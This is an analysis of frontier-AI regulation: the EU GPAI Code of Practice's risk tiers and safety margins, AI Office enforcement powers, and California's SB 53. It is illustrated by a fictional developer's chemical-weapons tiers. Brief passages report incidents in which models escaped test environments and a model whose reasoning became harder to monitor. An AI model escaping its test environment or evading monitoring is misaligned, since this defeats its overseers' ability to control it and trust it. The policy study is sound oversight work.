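The Code's first commitment is to adopt a safety framework. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must contain:

- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the **systemic risk tiers**, with a justification and an explanation of how the company uses them;
- a high-level description of the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
- for each risk with tiers, an estimate of when the company will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have already reached;
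- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and by what process.

The framework must also describe when the company runs lighter tests between full assessments, who is responsible for what, and how the company updates it.

The forecast, the most unusual item on this list, can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose a developer predicts that it will reach its next cyber tier within six months, but the safeguards it lists for that tier would take a year to build. A regulator reading the document could see that conflict, which would not be visible in a framework that only described the tiers.

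The item on outside input is much weaker. A company can satisfy it by stating that nobody outside the company has a say, just as it can with the "if at all" wording in the Seoul commitments.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four roles that Measure 8.1 requires companies to assign: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A company can be sure of meeting this measure if, among other things, a board committee does the overseeing and the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. But the measure doesn't say which of these people decides whether to release a model, so OpenAI's chief executive, for example, could keep the final decision.

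### What counts as a tier

Measure 4.1 sets the conditions for the risk tiers. A company must base them on what the model can do, though it may add other criteria, such as risk estimates or the model's tendency to behave in certain ways. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

The first condition would change some existing company rules. For example, xAI's benchmark limit could supplement a tier but not serve as one, because it measures refusals rather than capability. The condition about an unreached tier ensures that a company always has a limit ahead of it. Without it, once a model passed the top tier, every later model would fall into the same open-ended category, however much more dangerous it was.

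A company may use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk is not one of four that the Code specifies:

- CBRN attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The exception is for the other risks a company identifies, which could include risks to privacy, mental health or non-discrimination. Discrimination, for example, is hard to divide into capability tiers because a model can be more biased without being more capable, so a company might instead set a limit on how unequal the outcomes are. It must still use capability tiers for the four specified risks, even if it finds them awkward.

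Besides setting tiers, the company must describe how it uses them to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable, and justify why this approach ensures that the risks are acceptable. In the symbols used earlier, the company must explain how a tier, which is a capability limit *c\**, leads to a judgement about the residual risk *R*. Under the Code, Google DeepMind would have to justify what it treats as an "acceptable level" of risk, and OpenAI what it treats as enough to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

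The duty to consider overall risk is useful because a model could be just inside the limits for chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and those risks might be intolerable together even if each is tolerable alone. But "overall" refers to the risks from one model, and no measure in the Code adds up the risks from several companies' models.

The company must also include a **safety margin**. Using δ for the margin and *r\** for the most residual risk the company will accept, the rule for proceeding becomes:

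- *R* + δ ≤ *r\**.

The margin has to allow for three kinds of error. A model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when users give it new tools. The tests may not have drawn out everything it can do, and the company should consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Users may also find ways around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number or formula. Because the margin has to reflect uncertainty, a company with better tests can justify a narrower one, which gives companies a reason to improve their tests, as Anthropic's 2025 rule did.

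### What happens when a model's risk is too high

Measure 4.2 contains the main triggered obligation. A signatory may proceed with developing a model, placing it on the market or using it only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must make them acceptable before it proceeds. It has to:

1. hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
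2. add safety or security measures;
3. identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

For Amazon, Cohere and xAI, which have all signed this chapter, this adds a condition for halting development that METR did not find in the companies' own policies. Unlike Anthropic's current policy, Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a company without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can still avoid a pause by judging the risks acceptable, but it has to defend that judgement to the AI Office.

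Competitors' models can still affect a company's risk assessment. Companies may study the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk, and a company could use a rival's release to argue that its own model adds little risk. The AI Office has told signatories that marginal-risk clauses can apply only in exceptional circumstances, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

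Measure 4.2 has two weaknesses. It sets no deadline for restricting or recalling a model already on the market, the same gap as in the Seoul text. And although the measure covers development and internal use, the Code requires a full assessment only before release and when certain later events occur. Until release, companies run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a given amount of training compute, so a company could use a model internally for months before anyone fully assesses its risks.

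**Commitment 5** covers safety measures, such as filtering the training data, blocking dangerous outputs or giving access to vetted users first. These measures must withstand attempts to defeat them by jailbreaking or retraining the model. The more a company relies on a measure to make its case for the model, the more thoroughly it must test that measure. If a company relies on a classifier to reduce a severe risk to an acceptable level, the classifier needs much more testing than one that only adds further protection.

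Under Commitment 6, each company sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Since the Code counts senior researchers and infiltrated spies as insiders, Anthropic's narrowed ASL-3 standard would probably not have met this requirement on its own.

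This commitment exempts a model from all of these security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is free. But the capability level that a company may leave unprotected rises each time someone publishes the weights of a better model.

### The Model Report

While the framework describes a company's rules, the Model Report explains how it applied them to a particular model. The most important part is Measure 7.2, which requires the company to provide:

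- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The second item is an if-then rule in which a company names the conditions that would undermine its own case for releasing a model. For example, if that case depends on attackers not having a reliable jailbreak, the company should say so before one appears. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report when one of these conditions comes true, or when it has other reasonable grounds to think that events have materially undermined its justification. Those grounds include a change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident or near miss, and a new test that reveals more than the old one.

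The report must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, include all relevant test results, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can read what the model wrote. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can skip external evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then treat the lack of external evaluators as extra uncertainty. It can also skip both external evaluation and the routine updates if the model is no more capable or risky than one whose risks it has already found acceptable.

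### Changing the framework

A company can change its tiers. Measure 1.3 requires it to keep the framework up to date, and each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The company must also periodically assess the framework's adequacy and its own adherence to it, including any instances where it did not adhere.

CSET's argument that companies "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly" ahead of deployment decisions, because they define their tiers in advance, seems too strong. A company must approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, but the Code doesn't clearly apply this deadline to later updates. Even if it does, two weeks is short. A two-week rule would have blocked Anthropic's late change to its ASL-3 security standard, but probably not its change to the novel-weapons threshold. The changelog is the better protection,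 because the company has to explain a convenient change to someone who can compare it with the next release.

The main deadlines are:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model has systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework, or an update to it | Within five business days of approving it |
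| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Update the Model Report for a deliberate change to a released model | Before making the change available |
| Update the Model Report for other reasons | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| Update the reports on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, unless the model is unchanged, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is similarly safe to one already assessed |
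| Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | Within five business days of approving it |
| Assess the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it |
| Make a first report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |

The AI Office may see a company's risk tiers about a week before a launch, but the company need not submit its case for the model, or even an interim report giving its reasons for proceeding, until launch day. The Code therefore gives the Office no chance to approve a model before launch, and a company that misjudges a risk will already have customers when the Office starts reviewing its reasoning.

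### A chemical-risk example

Suppose a company, Tarn, plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. Chemical weapons fall under one of the Code's four specified risks, so Tarn has to use risk tiers. It bases them on an uplift study that scores non-experts' plans for a fictitious chemical attack from 0 to 100.

| Tier | Uplift without safeguards | Safeguards Tarn would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5 points | Refusal training and account monitoring |
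| 2 | At least 15 points | Classifiers that block dangerous requests, and security against organised criminals |
| 3 | At least 30 points | Access only for vetted laboratories, and stronger security during development |

Tarn adds 5 points to each result to allow for abilities its tests may have missed. At any tier, it will accept a model's risk only if people who try to get around the safeguards gain no more than 5 points, after applying a separate 2-point margin. It justifies this limit by arguing that such a small gain would not noticeably change how many attacks succeed. The AI Office might dispute that, since a small gain can matter a lot to someone whose chance of success starts near zero. Tarn also expects to have a Tier 3 model in 9 to 18 months.

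Tarn notified the Commission about the model on 11 January, so it must approve this framework by 8 February and give the AI Office access by 15 February at the latest. The chain then runs as follows:

| Step | What happens | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Set the tiers and margins (Measures 1.1 and 4.1) | Tarn approves its limits, reasons and forecast | Framework, version 1.0 |
| Test the model without safeguards (Commitment 3) | Uplift is 12 points, or 17 with the margin, so Tarn treats the model as Tier 2 | Test results for the Model Report |
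| Test it with safeguards (Commitment 5 and Measure 4.1) | Testers gain 6 points, or 8 with the margin, which is above the limit of 5 | Test results and a record of the decision not to proceed |
| Improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment (Measure 4.2) | Testers gain 2 points, or 4 with the margin, so Tarn releases the model | Model Report, with reasons for proceeding |
| Respond to a jailbreak that someone publishes in June (Measures 4.2 and 7.6) | Testers gain 9 points, or 11 with the margin. Tarn restricts chemistry questions to vetted users, retrains its classifiers and tests again | Updated Model Report, with a changelog |
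| Reassess the framework (Measure 1.3) | Tarn doubles the margin for safeguards from 2 points to 4 | Framework, version 1.1, with a changelog |

The Code requires a margin, but Tarn chose the size of the first one. Without that margin, the model's 12 points would have put it in Tier 1, and Tarn would not have needed the classifiers.

Tarn's Model Report names two conditions that would invalidate its reasons for proceeding: a published jailbreak that works reliably, and connecting the model to automated laboratory equipment. When the first occurs in June, Tarn does not need to debate whether it is serious enough to act on. If Tarn approves the updated report on 18 June, the AI Office must have it by 25 June. But no rule limits how many days Tarn can spend fixing its classifiers before it approves the update or restricts the model.

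To complete the report after the chemical assessment, Tarn has to repeat these steps for the rest of the CBRN category and for loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. It then has to argue that the overall risk is acceptable.

### Comparing OpenAI's framework with the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's own account of how it follows the Code. Daws (2026) reported on OpenAI's approach in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, two days before enforcement began.

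Much of the framework fits the Code. Its top two cyber tiers describe what a model can do, as Measure 4.1 requires, and its rule on recording why risks are acceptable closely follows Measure 7.2. The framework allows 30 days to publish material changes, longer than the five business days the Code allows for giving the AI Office an update, but publication serves a different audience, and the Code doesn't always require it.

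OpenAI's lack of risk tiers for manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code. Manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so Measure 4.1 does not allow other criteria to replace tiers, however immature the science is. OpenAI could reasonably reply that an invented tier would give false precision. That is an argument for changing the Code, which the AI Office will review at least every two years, but it does not satisfy the current requirement.

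The other problem arose when GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity. If the third cyber tier corresponds to Critical and is still the highest, there is no tier above the one Astra has reached, though Measure 4.1 requires one. OpenAI would also have nothing to forecast, because its next estimate should be for a tier higher than any its models have reached. To comply with the Code, OpenAI would need to define a fourth tier and safeguards for it. The Preparedness Framework has no level beyond Critical and does not require OpenAI to create one.

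### Could a lenient tier pass?

The obvious criticism of the Code is that it requires companies to justify their risk tiers but does not set the tiers itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office has to enforce the Code using companies' definitions, which it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Companies decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough.

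A lenient version of Tarn could move Tier 3 from 30 points to 60 and accept a gain of 20 points with safeguards in place. It could argue, at length and with good references, that hardly anyone who wants to make a chemical weapon can obtain the ingredients. Its tiers would still depend on capability, be measurable, and include one that the model has not reached. A regulator checking only those conditions would have to accept it.

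The strongest reply rests on the word "appropriate". Measure 4.1 applies it to the tiers, and the glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A tier so high that it never triggers useful protection doesn't serve that purpose. The Code also tells readers to interpret its measures in light of their aim, and recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The lenient Tarn's argument depends on data this poor, because nobody knows how many would-be attackers lack only the ingredients.

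The framework must also be "state of the art", which under the Code means going beyond best practice to the forefront of research and governance. Best practice is only what providers themselves accept as working best, so a group of lenient companies could lower it. The AI Office could therefore compare Tarn's 60 points with the 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues propose and ask why Tarn allows so much more. Tarn might be able to answer that the two studies use different tasks, but it couldn't simply reply that its competitors allow as much.

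*The state of the art* is a more useful standard for methods, such as classifiers and uplift studies, than for the level of risk a developer accepts. Researchers can show that one way of testing a model finds more than another, but no experiment can establish that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass poisoning is acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

Signatories must show that the overall risk is acceptable, but the Code has no independent definition of "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria as those that signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable. The lenient Tarn could then reason in a circle, arguing that its risk is acceptable because it meets the criteria, and that the criteria are sound because they admit only acceptable risks. To break the circle, the AI Office would have to decide for itself how much risk the Act allows.

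Tarn would also have to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which might show how much risk its tiers permit. But the Code accepts a qualitative estimate such as "moderate". A company that wrote "a 2% chance per year of a hundred deaths" would invite objections that it could avoid by writing "moderate", even if it meant the same thing. Allowing words makes leniency easier to hide, though requiring numbers would not clearly be an improvement, because the estimates are so bad.

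METR (2025) wrote a template framework that draws mainly on the Code and includes a section on risk tiers, but warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company that fills in every section might therefore have a framework that looks complete but does not control the risk.

There are decent reasons for not writing the levels into the Code. A number that is sensible today could soon be wrong, as the drafters fear is happening to the 10²⁵ compute threshold. A fixed uplift score would be hard to apply to companies that run different studies. A developer that has to make its own argument may also notice a danger that a common limit misses. These reasons support letting companies propose the levels, but not letting them make the final decision. On a fair reading of "appropriate", the Code doesn't give them that power.

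In practice, the AI Office could probably reject an extreme tier but not a moderately lenient one. If Tarn accepted a gain of 8 points instead of 5, the AI Office would struggle to show that 8 was inappropriate, even though the extra risk could be substantial. Outsiders would struggle more, because they might never see the tier. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces public scrutiny. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would show when one company accepts a risk that another considers intolerable, without dictating either company's choice.

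## The EU AI Office: how a regulator examines a developer's own tiers

Before the AI Office can challenge a company's risk tier, even an extreme one, it has to find out how the company chose it. The Office has had legal powers to do so since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists these powers by article of the AI Act. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

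### Four powers, applied to one limit

Tarn, the fictional company, released its model after deciding that people who tried to get around the safeguards should gain no more than 5 points on a 100-point test of planning a chemical attack. Suppose the AI Office doubts that limit.

The Office would probably start with Article 91, which lets it ask for any additional information it needs to check compliance, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Tarn has signed the Code, so it already has to hand over its framework and Model Report, and this power is most useful for getting the material behind them. The Office could ask for the raw scores from Tarn's tests, the minutes of the meeting that settled on 5 points, and earlier drafts of the framework. Tarn's testers gained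 4 points, including the safety margin. If a draft had put the limit at 3 and Tarn raised it after seeing that result, its argument for 5 would look like an excuse.

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model under Article 92. Tarn measured an uplift of 12 points without safeguards, added 5 for abilities its tests might have missed, and treated the model as Tier 2. If the Office's testers measured an uplift of 26 points, the same allowance would bring the total to 31, above the 30-point threshold for Tier 3, where Tarn's framework allows access only for vetted laboratories. Tarn could not answer that finding by rewriting its justification, though no test can show whether Tier 3 should start at 30 points or at 20.

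Under Article 93, the Office can require corrective or risk-mitigation measures, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In extreme cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It is less clear that the Office could make Tarn replace the 5 in its framework with a 3. It might not need to, because it could order the protection that a stricter limit would have triggered, such as closing chemistry questions to unvetted users. Tarn could contest the order in court, where the Office would be in a much stronger position with its own test results than with only a disagreement about a number.

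Article 101 caps fines for a model's provider at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. According to Mondaq's analysis, the Office must show that a breach was intentional or negligent. The Office can also seek a fine when a company ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. It would be much easier to prove that Tarn lied about how it chose 5 points than that the choice was negligent.

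### The requests of 24 August 2026

The Office first used Article 91 on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer for AI providers, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both give that date. Mondaq's analysis gives 29 August, which is too late because two news outlets had reported the requests by 26 August.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later gave slightly lower numbers in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, saying that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, but the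 Commission has not published a full list. The Commission did not send questions to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

The other early report, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, describes what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security;
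- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties. The Commission sent the requests with guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation.

Nothing on Euractiv's list directly concerns where a company has put its tiers or why. The list is a reasonable place for a new regulator to start because the answers are easier to check, such as whether a company gave its evaluators a version of the model without safeguards. The answers also affect how far the Office can trust a company's claim about which tier a model is in, since evaluators with two days and a heavily filtered model will probably miss a lot.

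The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which suggests they were not formal decisions, but Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe*, a news agency report, describes the requests to Chinese companies as binding. Euractiv partly reconciles the two, reporting that companies have a legal duty to answer, but that the Commission would respond to silence with a second request and could fine a company only if it ignored that one too. Mondaq's analysis doesn't mention the second request. It describes simple requests that companies may ignore without penalty, but these concern AI systems, the products built on models, and not the models themselves.

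### Follow-up questions about incidents

The Commission had received replies by 9 November and was still analysing them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

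Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. Of the questions reported so far, this is the closest to one about a tier's justification. A signatory can be obliged to update its Model Report after a serious incident, because the incident may undermine the company's reasons for proceeding. If OpenAI had argued that a model's risk was acceptable because its test environment was isolated, an escape would refute that argument even if OpenAI had measured the model's capabilities correctly.

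The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment as a safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. That limit is an intolerable-risk threshold, though a vague one. The Office could use Article 91 to ask how OpenAI measures the loss, what level Astra has reached, and what OpenAI would do if its next model were slightly worse.

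Accounts differ on how much the Commission knew about the incidents before they became public. MEP Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before publishing, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In November, Virkkunen said that companies did report incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That is a serious problem for a system that relies on companies to report their own incidents.

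The Commission may also face a legal challenge. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. A likely difficulty is that the incidents happened during testing, while the Act regulates companies that place models on the EU market.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a corrective order or a fine under these powers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use every stage of enforcement, up to fines and the removal of models from the market.

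### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office can also influence tiers before it investigates anyone. Companies that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce's purpose is the coherent application of the Code.

On 27 March 2026, the Taskforce discussed joint forecasts of when models will reach companies' risk tiers. Each signatory already has to forecast when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. A joint forecast would make outliers visible. If four developers expected to reach their next cyber tier within a year and a fifth expected to take four years, the Office could ask whether the fifth was further behind or had set its tier much higher. But companies can combine their forecasts only if they are predicting roughly the same thing. A forecast for Tarn's 30-point tier is little help in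 predicting when a rival will reach a tier that depends on whether a model can complete an attack without human help.

The meeting on 17 July dealt with marginal-risk clauses. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

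OpenAI's clause already has some safeguards, such as the duty to announce any change, but its use may not be exceptional. If someone publishes the weights of a model with High cyber capability and weak protections, a comparable unsafe model will be permanently available, and OpenAI could invoke the clause for every later release at that level. Anthropic's policy seems harder to reconcile with the Office's position, because lacking a significant lead over competitors is hardly an exceptional circumstance.

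The Office also explained in July how data on a model's use after release could inform risk assessments. Such data could help the Office test a developer's justification. If Tarn argued that hardly anyone tries to get chemical weapons advice from its model, the Office could ask how many such attempts Tarn's monitoring had found.

These statements are not law, because the Office cannot amend the Act or the Code in a meeting. A company would not break the law merely by relying on a marginal-risk clause in ordinary circumstances. The Office would have to show that the company had failed to meet its duties under Article 55, and EU courts ultimately decide what those duties require. But the Office also decides whom to investigate, so a signatory would be unwise to ignore its warning.

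Remarks in interviews carry even less weight. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa in October that a company which says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, although she thought such statements might be marketing. Taken literally, this is stricter than the Code, which lets a company release a dangerous model once safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It would also discourage companies from being honest about danger. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical when it could have argued that the model did not quite meet the definition, and a company that expected to lose the European market over that classification would have made the argument.

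### Who inside the company owns the risk

The Commission's report of 28 October on Measure 8.1 covers who makes these decisions. The measure describes four roles. Senior executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, can own that risk. A separate executive monitors them, and auditors and a board committee provide further checks.

The people who own the risk have the strongest reasons to release a model, but they also control the training runs, the staff and the launch dates. A risk officer who controls none of these can't reduce the risk much. The arrangement also makes it harder for the head of product to treat safety as another department's problem. It works only if the monitoring executive can find out what is happening and object in time.

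According to the European Commission, Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A monitor without computing power can't rerun a test that the research team says went well. Under Measure 8.3, companies must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which these people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

Since Measure 8.1 doesn't settle who makes the release decision, the AI Office probably most needs to see the record of that decision. It could use Article 91 to ask whether the monitoring executive objected to a tier, whether the board committee saw the objection, and who overruled it. A framework that passed through all four roles with no recorded disagreement would warrant closer examination.

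The report is an interpretation, so it isn't binding either, but its method could help the Office examine tiers. The method is to interpret a rule by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, along with general principles of EU law. Under one of these principles, *effet utile*, a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. That supports reading "appropriate" in Measure 4.1 to exclude a tier too high to trigger any safeguard. Another principle, proportionality, also protects companies, because the Office could not insist on a very low tier if the extra safeguards would cost a great deal and prevent almost no harm.

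### Can the Office reject a tier?

The Office can demand a company's reasons, but to reject them it needs access to the model, data it can compare across companies, and a benchmark for how much risk is too much.

The Office's access to models now depends mostly on capacity. Before August, it depended on what companies offered, and voluntary access can be unreliable. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Pisonero Hernández quotes Virkkunen as saying that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the Office had its full powers.

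But the right to test a model is not much use without people and equipment. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The EU then announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Depending on how many of the new staff work on safety, the Office would have about four to eight safety staff for each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions. Those people also have to read the frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. The Commission has sought outside technical help, including for evaluating AI agents, and was building its own secure test environments in September. Virkkunen said in July that the EU aimed to have its additional evaluation capacity operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then, the Office will probably find it hard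 to repeat a developer's largest tests, let alone run a long uplift study with volunteers.

Hungary has proposed a more direct solution, placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Employees can also report to the Office through a confidential whistleblower tool. An employee who saw Tarn raise its limit the week before a launch could tell the Office which drafts to request.

The Office is in some ways better placed than anyone else to compare developers, because it receives unredacted frameworks and detailed test results from every signatory, while each company sees only its own. But companies measure differently, which makes their results harder to compare. In its tests of what Astra can do, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible, and it is the cautious choice, but another developer could count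 refusals as failures.

Suppose that a model completes 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20, and that two companies each start a tier at a score of 60.

| How the company counts refusals | Score | Has the model reached the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 70 | Yes |
| As failures | 50 | No |

The two companies' written tiers would be identical, but only one company would have to add safeguards. A regulator that compared the frameworks without reading their scoring rules would conclude that they were equally strict.

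The Office could avoid much of this by running the same test on every company's model. It could then place each tier on a common scale without making anyone adopt a standard definition. Capacity is one obstacle. Another is that, according to Mondaq, the Office runs its own evaluation when the information it has gathered is insufficient, so a company that answered every question fully could object to a routine test.

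The Office most lacks a benchmark for the acceptable level of risk, because the Code doesn't set one and better tests can't supply it. For now, the Office is likely to have more success against tiers that the developer can't justify by its own reasoning. It can ask why Tarn accepts a larger gain for chemical weapons than for biological ones, or why the limit moved shortly before a launch, and a poor answer would be evidence that Tarn chose the number for convenience. The Office would catch careless and opportunistic companies this way, but it would find it much harder to challenge a company that was consistently and openly lenient from the start.

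The Office could issue guidance on tiers without waiting for a new law, much as it told companies in August what a good external evaluation involves. The guidance could include a range of limits that the Office would normally accept and the evidence it would expect from a company outside that range. Companies could still argue for a different limit, but the Office would no longer have to argue against each one from scratch.

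### Meta and other developers that have not signed

Meta refused to sign the Code, but it has the same duties as signatories under Article 55 and faces the same maximum fines. The European Commission says that signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The law firm Jones Day (2025) warned that companies without the Code or a comparable framework would find compliance more complex and might face closer scrutiny.

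It is not publicly known whether Meta received safety questions in August. Virkkunen didn't name the company, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. Borak lists Meta's models, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, among those involved in recent hacking incidents.

Meta doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on tiers. It can use thresholds that are not measurable, define no tier beyond the one its models have reached, and make no forecast. It also doesn't have to send its framework to the AI Office within five days; the Office would have to request it. But Meta must still show that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, and the Office can ask how its thresholds achieve this. The Office could ask, for example, whether a rival's release could take a model back below Meta's critical threshold, since the definition includes the word "uniquely".

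The Office addressed its warning about marginal-risk clauses to signatories, so Meta, which isn't one, could say that it doesn't apply. The Office would then have to argue from the general wording of Article 55 rather than a specific measure. This would make a breach harder to prove, but it would also leave Meta less sure that it was complying. A developer with conventional thresholds gains little from this uncertainty. One with unusually lenient thresholds might prefer it, despite getting more questions from the Office, because it would have fewer written rules to follow.

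## California, New York and Illinois: laws that hold developers to their own thresholds

California's SB 53 is mandatory for large developers, unlike the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. The state's Attorney General can seek a fine when a developer violates its own framework, but California doesn't set or approve the thresholds. New York and Illinois now have similar laws.

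### Who and what SB 53 covers

Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a company's duties depend on its training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

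Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. Other frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means that a start-up that raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model before selling anything would have no duty to state a threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

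A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
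- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets the severity part of a risk threshold but describes likelihood only as "material", so a company could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as material or not. The "single incident" condition can also exclude large losses spread across several incidents. If a model carried out 20 unrelated cyberattacks that each caused $100 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would reach the limit.

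The definition handles competitors' models well, though. It excludes the risk from information that is already available in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model. A company therefore can't argue that its model's advice on weapons is harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. Google DeepMind's CBRN baseline works similarly.

### Publishing a threshold and complying with it

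The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists in full. One is how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, uses outside assessors, and manages the risk from models it uses only internally. The company must also describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

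A duty to describe an approach is fairly weak. Tarn, the fictional developer with a chemical-weapons tier at 30 points of uplift, would satisfy it, and would still satisfy it with a more lenient tier at 60. California doesn't require a measurable tier, a safety margin or a justification for the chosen level, all of which the EU's Code requires.

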